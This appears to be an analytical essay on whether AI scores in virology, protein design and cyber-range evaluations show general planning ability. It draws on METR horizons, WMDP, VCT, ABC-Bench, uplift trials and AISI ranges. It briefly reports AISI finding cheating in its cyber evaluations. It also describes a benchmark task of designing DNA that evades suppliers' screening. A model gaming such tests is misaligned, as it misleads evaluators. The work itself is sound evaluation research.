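GPT-5's results are hard to reconcile with a single failure rate for all tasks. At that rate, it would have a 63% chance of finishing a 90-minute task once, but only about a 6% chance of finishing it six times in a row, and even less for longer tasks. Yet for about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt. The kind of task evidently mattered more than chance failures accumulating over its length.

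Ord's model can still hold in a weaker form, in which each task has its own constant failure rate. The average success rate across many tasks then falls more slowly with length than a single half-life implies, because long tasks with low failure rates can still be completed. This version fits GPT-5 better but is much less useful for prediction, because it requires knowing the new task's failure rate, which a short test of a different skill doesn't measure.

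Another problem is Fithian's finding that tasks barely get harder for AIs between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If the failure rate per minute were constant, failures would be many times as common on 30-minute tasks as on 2-minute ones.

Task length sometimes has almost nothing to do with difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 questions about videos, and measured only the length of the segments needed to answer each question. Each doubling of that length changed the success rate by −0.9 percentage points (95% interval −2.1 to +0.3). METR suspects that longer videos don't require more basic steps. For example, a question might require comparing two moments, whether they are ten seconds or half an hour apart.

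On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price also didn't significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded.

### Predicting agent scores from cheaper tests

A more direct way to test the reach premise is to predict agents' scores from short questions. This could also save developers money. According to figures in *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, while a typical short question costs about a cent or less.

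Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, reduced standard benchmark scores for about 100 public models to a few underlying components. They could then predict how GPT-4 would do on agent benchmarks from its scores on simpler, non-agentic ones. This early result was encouraging, especially because they used weaker models to predict a stronger one, which is a demanding test. But far fewer of the models had agent scores, and the agents of 2024 could complete only short tasks, so success with GPT-4 is weak evidence about projects lasting days.

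Two later studies seem to contradict each other. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared base models' scores on general benchmarks with the agent scores of their finished versions. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools. Six base models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, but their finished versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on a coding test and a set of school mathematics problems also correlated weakly with the agent scores.

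Song and colleagues used short questions to predict agent scores and did much better. Their data covered 14 models, 4 agent benchmarks and 19 non-agentic benchmarks containing nearly 60,000 questions. For each agent benchmark, they selected a small set of questions, favouring those on which models' results tracked the agent scores and those that captured the main differences among the models. They then used linear regression to predict a model's agent score from its answers.

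The method was tested by leaving out one model at a time, choosing the questions and fitting the regression on the others, and then predicting the left-out model's score. The average error was under 4%. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.80, and the method picked the better of two models about 85% of the time. A proxy of 100 questions did well and cost less than a hundredth as much as a full agent evaluation.

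| Study | Models | Predictor | Unseen models? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | About 100 overall | Components of standard benchmark scores | Yes, a stronger model | Close prediction of GPT-4's agent scores |
| Qin and colleagues | 6 in the MMLU comparison | Whole-benchmark scores of base models | No, correlations only | 30-point spread at nearly equal MMLU scores |
| Song and colleagues | 14 | Selected questions from 19 benchmarks | Yes, one at a time | Average error under 4% |

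Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Qin and colleagues measured the models before their final training, and developers can put very different amounts of agent practice into that training. Song and colleagues tested finished models, whose short answers could already reflect such practice.

The models in the MMLU comparison also had almost identical MMLU scores, which would make any correlation look weak. If two tests correlate at 0.73 across all models, the median Epoch AI found between benchmarks, they would correlate at only about 0.21 among models whose scores on the first test are a fifth as spread out. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Zhu predicted professional and tool-use scores well from other benchmarks, but used a much more varied group of models.

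The choice of questions explains another part of the difference. Song and colleagues drew on tests of planning, debugging, tool use and searching through code, and kept the questions that best matched the agent benchmark in question. Qin and colleagues themselves got better results when they chose short questions more carefully, turning successful agent runs into 5,982 questions. For example, a question might show a model the first steps of a software repair and ask for the next command, or ask it to choose the best plan for the next step. Scores on these questions tracked later agent performance more closely than general benchmarks did, so short tasks can provide some information about long ones if they test the right things.

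PACE's figures still warrant some caution. With 14 models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.47 to 0.93, and 85% accuracy means getting about 14 of the 91 pairs of models wrong. Three of the four agent benchmarks involve software, and most SWE-bench Verified tasks take an engineer less than an hour. PACE also tested its predictions on a model left out of a known group, which is easier than predicting next year's best model.

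The APTBench comparison is the closer parallel to inferring general capability from a dangerous skill. Someone who has only a virology score has one test, chosen because the skill is dangerous, rather than 100 questions selected to match long projects. They also often want to compare models that score about the same on that test.

Rating a test's questions on general demand scales is one way to check whether the test requires the right abilities and knowledge. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used 18 scales to rate how much each question demands of, for example, reasoning or a particular kind of knowledge. They built ability profiles for 15 models from the models' results at each level of demand, then used the ratings to predict success on individual questions. These predictions were better than those from strong alternative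 methods, especially on tasks and benchmarks that the predictor hadn't seen.

The study used self-contained questions rather than long agent runs, so it doesn't show that the scales can predict performance on a week-long task. But a developer could use the same approach on a virology test. If the questions require a lot of specialised knowledge and hardly any planning, a high score doesn't show whether the model can plan well.

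### Domains with much shorter horizons

A model's horizon can differ greatly between domains, even where task length predicts difficulty within each one. METR's July 2025 study estimated horizons from public scores on nine existing benchmarks. Where only an overall percentage was available, METR assumed that success fell with task length about as steeply as on its own task suite, then calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

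In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, horizons were between about 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. In visual computer use, where an agent operates websites and ordinary programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. They grew at a similar rate but were about two years behind, which is consistent with a gap of five to seven doublings at four months each.

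Inaccurate mouse clicks may have caused much of the gap. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, presents the screen as an image, and its creators found that such clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined. An agent that hits the right spot only 90% of the time and can't correct a miss will fail within seven clicks about half the time. But METR points out that clicking might not explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents could read a web page's underlying structure instead of an image.

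Scores have since risen a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (2026) reported 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, slightly above the 72.4% people achieved. The gap in horizons may not have closed, however. OSWorld tasks take people only a few minutes, and on METR's method a 75% success rate implies a horizon about 3.6 times the length of a typical task, or something like ten minutes. The best software horizons at the time were around twelve hours. The true gap could be much smaller, because a benchmark of short tasks can't measure a long horizon.

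Computer use may therefore have been an example of delayed transfer, in which improvement came later but at about the same speed. In self-driving, by contrast, METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's system doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate, it would grow 3.5-fold in three years, compared with about 500-fold for a skill that doubles every four months. If two abilities grow at such different rates, a relation between them that held among last year's models will badly overpredict the slower ability in next year's models.

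These estimates are noisy. OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind in the study, and METR had no task-level results for it. The study also left out most kinds of work. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills these benchmarks mostly don't test. METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

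### Work that nobody can check quickly

Verifiable tasks, where a program can quickly check whether the model succeeded, are well suited to reinforcement learning. Choosing a research direction is much harder to train because a good choice may take months to produce results and a bad one can look clever at first.

In its November 2026 update, METR included tasks that depend more on this kind of judgment. According to Newsroom America, which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it had rated models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

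METR's pre-release tests now mix the two kinds of task. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, where the result is easy to measure. It also used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments and an open-ended research task called Sunlight, in which an agent investigates a question and writes a report. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, based mainly on the training contest and information from Anthropic. METR limited this conclusion to verifiable tasks, and thought that Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development.

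OpenAI's use of AI in its own research shows a similar unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

In November, the company published success rates for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). Code is usually easier to check than a research idea, so ease of checking doesn't fully explain these differences. Even within one company and one field, success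 on one kind of task was a poor guide to success on another.

Length also seems to matter less in this work than in METR's suite. Naam compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmarks, with estimates from inside OpenAI and Google that are 133 and 177 times shorter, or about 12 and 9 minutes. If OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time at 12 minutes and 46% of the time at around three hours, their success rate falls more slowly with length than GPT-5's did on METR's tasks. A good share of the failures must come from something other than length.

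Naam addresses the objection that some of the assigned tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of them were, no agent could succeed more than 85% of the time at any length, and even an excellent agent would have an extremely short 80% horizon. This would make the comparison with METR's cleaner tasks unfair. But people hand out impossible or badly described jobs, and noticing that a job is impossible is part of working independently.

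Research tasks also differ in how quickly an agent gets feedback. An agent that can test its choices sees the results and can recover from a poor one, but it gets no such correction when it has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it.

An agent's success at improving a piece of software is weak evidence that it could plan a year of research. The agent can try twenty changes to the software in an afternoon, but someone planning a year of research must reject most ideas without trying them.

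The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. METR had pointed out in July 2025 that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. The best-known benchmark results may therefore overstate what models can do when success is hard to define.

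The best reply is that open-ended work is also improving fast, but from a lower starting point. Models went from clearly below METR's bar for designing evaluations to borderline above it in a year. A growing gap is also compatible with a constant delay. If two abilities double every four months and one is two years behind, the stronger ability's time horizon will always be 64 times as long. The difference in hours will keep growing even though the delay stays at two years.

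A year's progress on one kind of task only weakly supports that reply, and better evidence will be hard to get. Suppose testers asked a model to pick the better research proposal in each of 100 pairs, and it agreed with experts 60% of the time. The margin of error would be about 10 points, so the result would be hard to distinguish from guessing, and the experts could be wrong about some pairs. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify tasks, so it may be a long time before anyone can tell a two-year delay from a lasting gap.

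Most virology and hacking tests have answers that a script or a marking guide can check. A high score on these tests is therefore stronger evidence that a model could write a large program to a clear specification than that it could manage a project whose mistakes stay hidden for months.

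## What biology results say about planning and execution

Biology tests range from single questions to laboratory projects lasting weeks, so they are a good way to judge how far skill at answering questions carries over to planning and execution. The best-known results come from the tests that require the least planning and execution.

| Kind of test | Who decides what to do next | Who carries it out |
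|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Nobody | Nobody |
| Troubleshooting questions | Mostly the question's author | Nobody |
| Agent tasks | The model, within one step of a longer process | The model, in software |
| Complete written protocols | The model, or a person with its help | Nobody |
| Laboratory trials | A person with the model's advice | The person |

### Questions about dangerous knowledge

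The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help an attacker. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 4,157 questions, each with four answer options. Publishing the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to those facts or is closely related to them.

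Li and colleagues, who made the benchmark, expect a model with a low score to lack the knowledge it would need to help with misuse. But they warn that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon, so they don't assume the reach premise. By April 2025, OpenAI's o1 had scored about 87%, compared with 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025).

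The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is more practical. Its 322 questions, written with 57 virologists, concern problems that come up in real experiments, and many include images. On questions from each expert's own speciality, GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts, o1 better than 89% and o3 better than 95%. The average expert scored about 22%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%.

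The experts' low score partly reflects the strict marking. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every correct one. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, the experts' 22% would mean judging 74% of statements correctly, and the model's 57% would mean judging 89% correctly. The model is still clearly ahead, but scoring two and a half times as high doesn't mean it knows two and a half times as much virology.

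A common doubt about WMDP is that theory may not help in a laboratory. AI Frontiers argues that the VCT answers this doubt, but the VCT does so only in part. Someone who can say why an experiment failed has useful practical knowledge, but in a VCT question, the writer has already noticed the failure, described it and left out everything irrelevant. In a real project, much of the work is deciding what to try and noticing that something has gone wrong.

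### The "Safetywashing" correlations

In 2024, a study found that WMDP scores were closely related to general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to know which safety benchmarks measure something other than capability. They combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the first principal component. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark:

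| WMDP score correlated with | Biology questions | Chemistry questions | Cyber questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | −87.5% | −81.1% | −86.0% |
| Training compute | −91.1% | −83.0% | −85.7% |

Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. On WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge, more correct answers therefore meant a lower score. The minus signs mean that more capable models tended to know more. With that scoring reversed, the biosecurity correlation is +0.875, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.94 for 26 models.

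That supports the shared-cause premise, but less strongly than it seems. The 12 ordinary benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. A thirteenth benchmark that correlated with each of them at 0.675 would correlate with their average at about 0.81, because averaging reduces noise. WMDP's correlations are therefore about what you would expect from another general-knowledge exam.

Training compute may explain nearly all of the correlation between biosecurity knowledge and capability. Among base models, capability and training compute correlated at 0.965. If the same was true of chat models, the partial correlation adjusted for compute would be close to zero. If the chat-model figure was 0.90, it would be about 0.3, so this is only a rough check. Compute could well be a shared cause, since a model learns more virology and more of everything else in a larger training run. But a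 WMDP score would then be of little use for judging which of two models trained with the same compute was better in general. Developers can also break the link by filtering biology out of the training data.

The finding is also about knowledge, not agency. The 12 benchmarks tested subjects such as science, common sense and school mathematics, and none required a model to use tools or carry out a long task. The models were also small or old by current standards. The correlations are good historical evidence that models with more general knowledge also had more dangerous knowledge, but they don't show whether models with more of either were better at running a project.

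### Three agent tasks

ABC-Bench, presented in 2026, comes closer to testing agency. In each of its three tasks, a model uses software tools to make a working product: DNA fragments that will join into a given sequence, fragments that also get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, or a program for a laboratory robot. Liu and colleagues tested eight models ten times on each task. For comparison, they paid biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming to spend up to five hours on a task.

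| Model | Fragment design | Passing order checks | Robot program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71* | Mostly refused | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70* | Refused | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00* | Refused | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | Refused | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
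| Human experts (average) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

*\*The model refused at least half of the attempts, and the score covers only the rest.*

Every score in the table is above the expert average. The models were weakest at getting past the order checks, the only task without a published method to follow. Liu and colleagues conclude that models apply established methods well but are worse at creative steps.

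The ranking of the models changes a lot between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored far below the older Sonnet 4 on fragment design and far above it on the robot program. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between those two tasks is about −0.35. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.85 to 0.5, so the true correlation could be moderately positive. Refusals add to the uncertainty, because the attempts a model agrees to may be easier or harder than those it refuses. But if models rank so differently on two short tasks in one area of biology, neither ranking can be a dependable guide to general agency.

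A model can also score higher on knowledge and do worse at a design task. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 on the VCT and has a longer METR time horizon, but in Anthropic's tests it did worse than both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 at designing DNA that passes the order checks. Refusals probably weren't the reason, since Anthropic also tested a version without safeguards.

ABC-Bench may also measure programming as much as biology. Liu and colleagues call this its most important limitation, because a model that can find and understand the relevant methods can do most of the remaining work by writing code. The format also put the human experts at a disadvantage. Biologists normally design fragments with a dedicated program or by hand, and several of the experts lost marks through coding errors. Because of this overlap with programming, ABC-Bench scores are more likely than VCT scores to track performance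 on METR's software tasks, but a good ABC-Bench score also adds less evidence of general agency to what those tasks already provide.

Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task on a real machine. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the programs from a commercial kit's instructions and photographs of the robot, and all three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. The model did better than in simulation, where it didn't always check its work. In the laboratory, a human assistant tried to run each program and passed on any error messages, and the model usually fixed the fault at once. So the model relied on the person and the machine for part of the execution, which was noticing that something had failed. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

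### Writing the whole plan

The UK AI Security Institute has published results for both single questions and longer biology work, on models released up to October 2025. People with PhDs scored 38% on its private, open-ended biology questions. In 2022, models scored about 40% below that, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% above it. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored nearly 90% higher than the experts' 44%.

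Models had the relevant knowledge and could do individual steps, but they did less well when they had to combine those steps. They could find DNA sequences in online databases even when the instructions didn't name the sequences or say where to look. However, they struggled to design a complete plasmid, a ring of DNA that researchers use in genetic engineering, because they made mistakes such as joining the sequences in the wrong order.

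Models have improved since then. In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks that test a design process from start to finish, slightly above Opus 4.6's 0.79 and 0.91. These scores are high enough that the tasks may soon be too easy to be useful for comparing models.

In a harder test by Anthropic, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but published procedure. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. Ten people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 such mistakes, and twelve using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Nobody produced a complete working protocol.

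An average of 4.3 fatal mistakes across 18 points is an error rate of 24% per point. If mistakes were independent, a protocol with that error rate would have less than a 1% chance of having no fatal mistakes. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, but even an average of 1.8 would give only a 15% chance of a flawless protocol. For a 50% chance, the average would have to fall to about 0.7. Protocols can therefore improve a lot, as they did between these two models, while most of them would still fail.

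Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols by itself, averaging 4.0 fatal mistakes each. Having a biologist in charge made little difference, so the model's own planning was probably a large part of the problem. In separate tests, experts found similar weaknesses. The model was very good at summarising research across several fields, but it chose complicated plans over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and often elaborated on a bad idea without questioning it. A virology question with a fixed list of statements would reveal few of these faults.

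### Novices at the computer and at the bench

Three uplift studies, using models available in 2025 or earlier, gave very different results:

| Study | Task | With models | Without models | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Write a feasible protocol | – | – | Odds multiplied by 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight sets of computer-based biology problems | Over 17% | About 5% | Odds multiplied by 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
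| Hong and colleagues | Complete three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Success rate multiplied by 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Zhang and colleagues studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten from non-science backgrounds answered questions, alternating between using several leading models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one longer task, either with the models or with only the internet. On the VCT, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, which is higher than the average expert's score.

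Novices with access to models often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with models scored 25%. Novices had to decide when to trust a model's answer, and they sometimes decided badly. On a long virology task, novices did no better with models (0.53) than without them (0.58). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of what a model could add. That would mean the models had mainly been helping people find information. However, an accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals make the virology result less reliable.

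*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger and more realistic laboratory trial. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that together model the process of making a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so, compared with five of the 76 without.

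The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. They also succeeded at growing cells more often (69% compared with 55%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These models most likely gave these users a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

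### Why the expert-level scores didn't carry over

A model can answer questions better than experts and still help its users little in the lab, because an experiment requires more than correct answers. Suppose a novice completes a step only by asking the right question, getting a correct answer from the model, and carrying out the advice properly. With invented probabilities of 60%, 50% and 20%, the chance of success is 6%. Raising the model's accuracy from 50% to 90% increases that chance to only about 11%. In a group of 77 people, that means about eight successes instead of five, a difference a trial could easily miss.

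The trial found problems with all three. Experts wrote the VCT questions in precise technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded an image, even though the VCT tests image analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. The models also made serious mistakes, often giving people the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, so people with models ordered supplies sooner but not more accurately.

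Only the last of these problems is evidence about the model's own ability. The people in the trial did the physical work and much of the planning, so a better result might have come from more skilful participants or equipment that was easier to use. Nor does the poor result show that a model connected to laboratory robots would have failed. An uplift study is the right way to estimate how much a model would help a novice, but a poor way to estimate how well the model could run a project by itself.

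How much people used the models isn't a reliable guide either. In internal studies by the UK AI Security Institute, novices who interacted more with a model during laboratory work were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relation when the task was growing cells. Persistent people may both ask more questions and do better experiments, so such a correlation wouldn't show that the extra advice helped.

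The best objection to relying on this trial is that its models are old. Participants got GPT-5 only in the seventh of the eight weeks, and today's models are far better at long tasks. Hong and colleagues point out that newer models might help novices considerably more. That is a good reason to repeat the trial, but it doesn't justify assuming that a higher VCT score would have changed the result.

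Hong and colleagues point out that newer models might help novices considerably more. That possibility is a good reason to repeat the trial, but it doesn't justify assuming that a higher VCT score would have changed the result.

### From general capability to protein design

OpenAI's work on proteins is evidence for the opposite inference, from general capability to skill in a domain. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could use reasoning and code to design proteins, a task that specialised biology models usually perform.

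In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (凤凰网, 2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, but the two figures don't come from a direct comparison. Success also varied a lot by target, with one target accounting for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one, according to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

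On a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a required structure, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI acknowledges that its models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence and may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

These results make it more plausible that a very capable general model will also be good at specialised biology, even without specialised tools for the design itself. Anthropic found something similar with unpublished RNA sequences, which a model couldn't have memorised. Mythos Preview's average result beat those of three-quarters of 57 people from the specialist job market, both at predicting how well sequences would work and at designing new ones.

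But the same results also show why success in biology isn't enough to infer general capability. RFdiffusion is good at designing proteins but can't manage a project, write a report or move a company's accounts. It is a real example of the specialist "model B" described earlier. If you knew only that a system's designs attached to their targets 15% of the time, you couldn't tell whether it was a general agent or a protein-design program.

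### The weakest premise

Reach is the weakest premise for biology. Most biology tests involve too little planning to provide much evidence about it, and models have performed much less impressively on those that involve more. Validity is also a concern, especially when models refuse, but testers can reduce the problem with better marking and versions of a model without safeguards. The shared-cause premise has reasonable support among general-purpose models, at least for knowledge.

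The timing of past progress supports the same conclusion, because models could answer virology questions at expert level well before they could reliably complete tasks of even a few hours. In April 2025, o3 did better than 95% of expert virologists on the VCT. By the middle of that year, the best models the UK AI Security Institute tested completed only a little over 40% of software tasks that take a person an hour.

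Today's leading models have both high virology scores and long time horizons, so inferring one from the other would often give the right answer. However, most of the support for that inference comes from knowing that the model is recent and general-purpose. A high VCT score would add little further evidence of a long time horizon, while a complete protocol without fatal mistakes would add considerably more.

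## What cyber results say about planning and execution

Cyber tests should be better evidence of general agentic capability than biology tests. Some of them require a model to plan an operation and carry it out alone over many hours, and because all the work happens in software, the result doesn't depend on a novice's lab skills. But hacking is so similar to ordinary programming that success at it may be weak evidence of ability in other kinds of work.

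### Isolated tasks and cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 96 isolated cyber tasks. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest usually require at least ten years in the field. Each task tests a specific skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, has similar "atomic" tasks. According to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the company keeps them private so that models are less likely to memorise the answers.

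On a cyber range, a model must complete a whole chain of attack steps. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a company network of about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has 7 steps.

An isolated task can be hard, but its designer has already done much of the planning. The setup guarantees that there is a weakness, that the model can reach it and that exploiting it will finish the job. On a range, the model has to find out what the network contains, choose which leads to follow, keep track of what it found hours earlier and abandon routes that don't work.

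A range also tests individual skills, which makes failures hard to interpret. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. When Claude Mythos Preview first failed Cooling Tower, for example, it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial ones. Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving a stalled model the result of the step it couldn't do and seeing how far it then gets.

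### Results on the first two ranges

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released over 18 months. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). No model finished the range until Mythos Preview did so in April 2026, as described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and also OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

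| Model | Solved The Last Ones | Solved Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |

With only ten attempts each, any single difference among the last three rows could be luck, but the gap between Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones is too large to be luck.

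Counting steps can make a model look closer to finishing than it is. The best run in the seven-model study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours (43%). The later steps evidently take longer. AISI has since estimated that the whole range would take about 20 hours, so the length of the task is also uncertain.

Results also depend heavily on how many tokens a model can use. AISI found that each tenfold increase in the token budget brought a roughly constant improvement, with no sign of levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with Opus 4.6 going from 9.8 steps to about 16. The operator needed no special skill to get these gains.

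If Opus 4.6 kept gaining about six steps for every tenfold increase in tokens, it would need several hundred times as many tokens to complete all 32 steps. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85, so a complete attack would cost tens of thousands of dollars. The extrapolation is too long to be reliable, but it shows that a failure on a range can partly reflect the token budget.

The validity premise also needs checking for cyber results. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A solved cyber range is therefore good evidence of planning only if someone has checked how the model solved it.

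### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* gave results for its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't plant a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI had expected it to take much longer to solve.

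| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Given only an objective, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. This behaviour is the part of the result that matters most for general agency, because research in many fields requires the same activities.

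Some test conditions made the network easier to attack than a real one. The most important for judging the models' planning was that no person or AI responded to intrusions, although the range had automated protection on its machines. A real attacker has to plan for defenders who may notice the attack and change the network while it is happening.

An error in the network's setup also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, a stage AISI had meant to include. Nobody knows how often they would have succeeded without the error. The network was small and had neither real users nor the clutter of an old network, so there was less to keep track of. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

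AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which greatly affect what the public could do with the models. This is the right choice when measuring ability, because a refusal would have hidden what a model could do. AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% on the Zero Energy network. How well the models would do on other networks is much less certain, because all twelve attempts were on the same one. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is also hard to interpret, because if success depends on one or two very difficult steps, a modest improvement could take a model from never solving a range to always solving it.

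### Cyber and software time horizons

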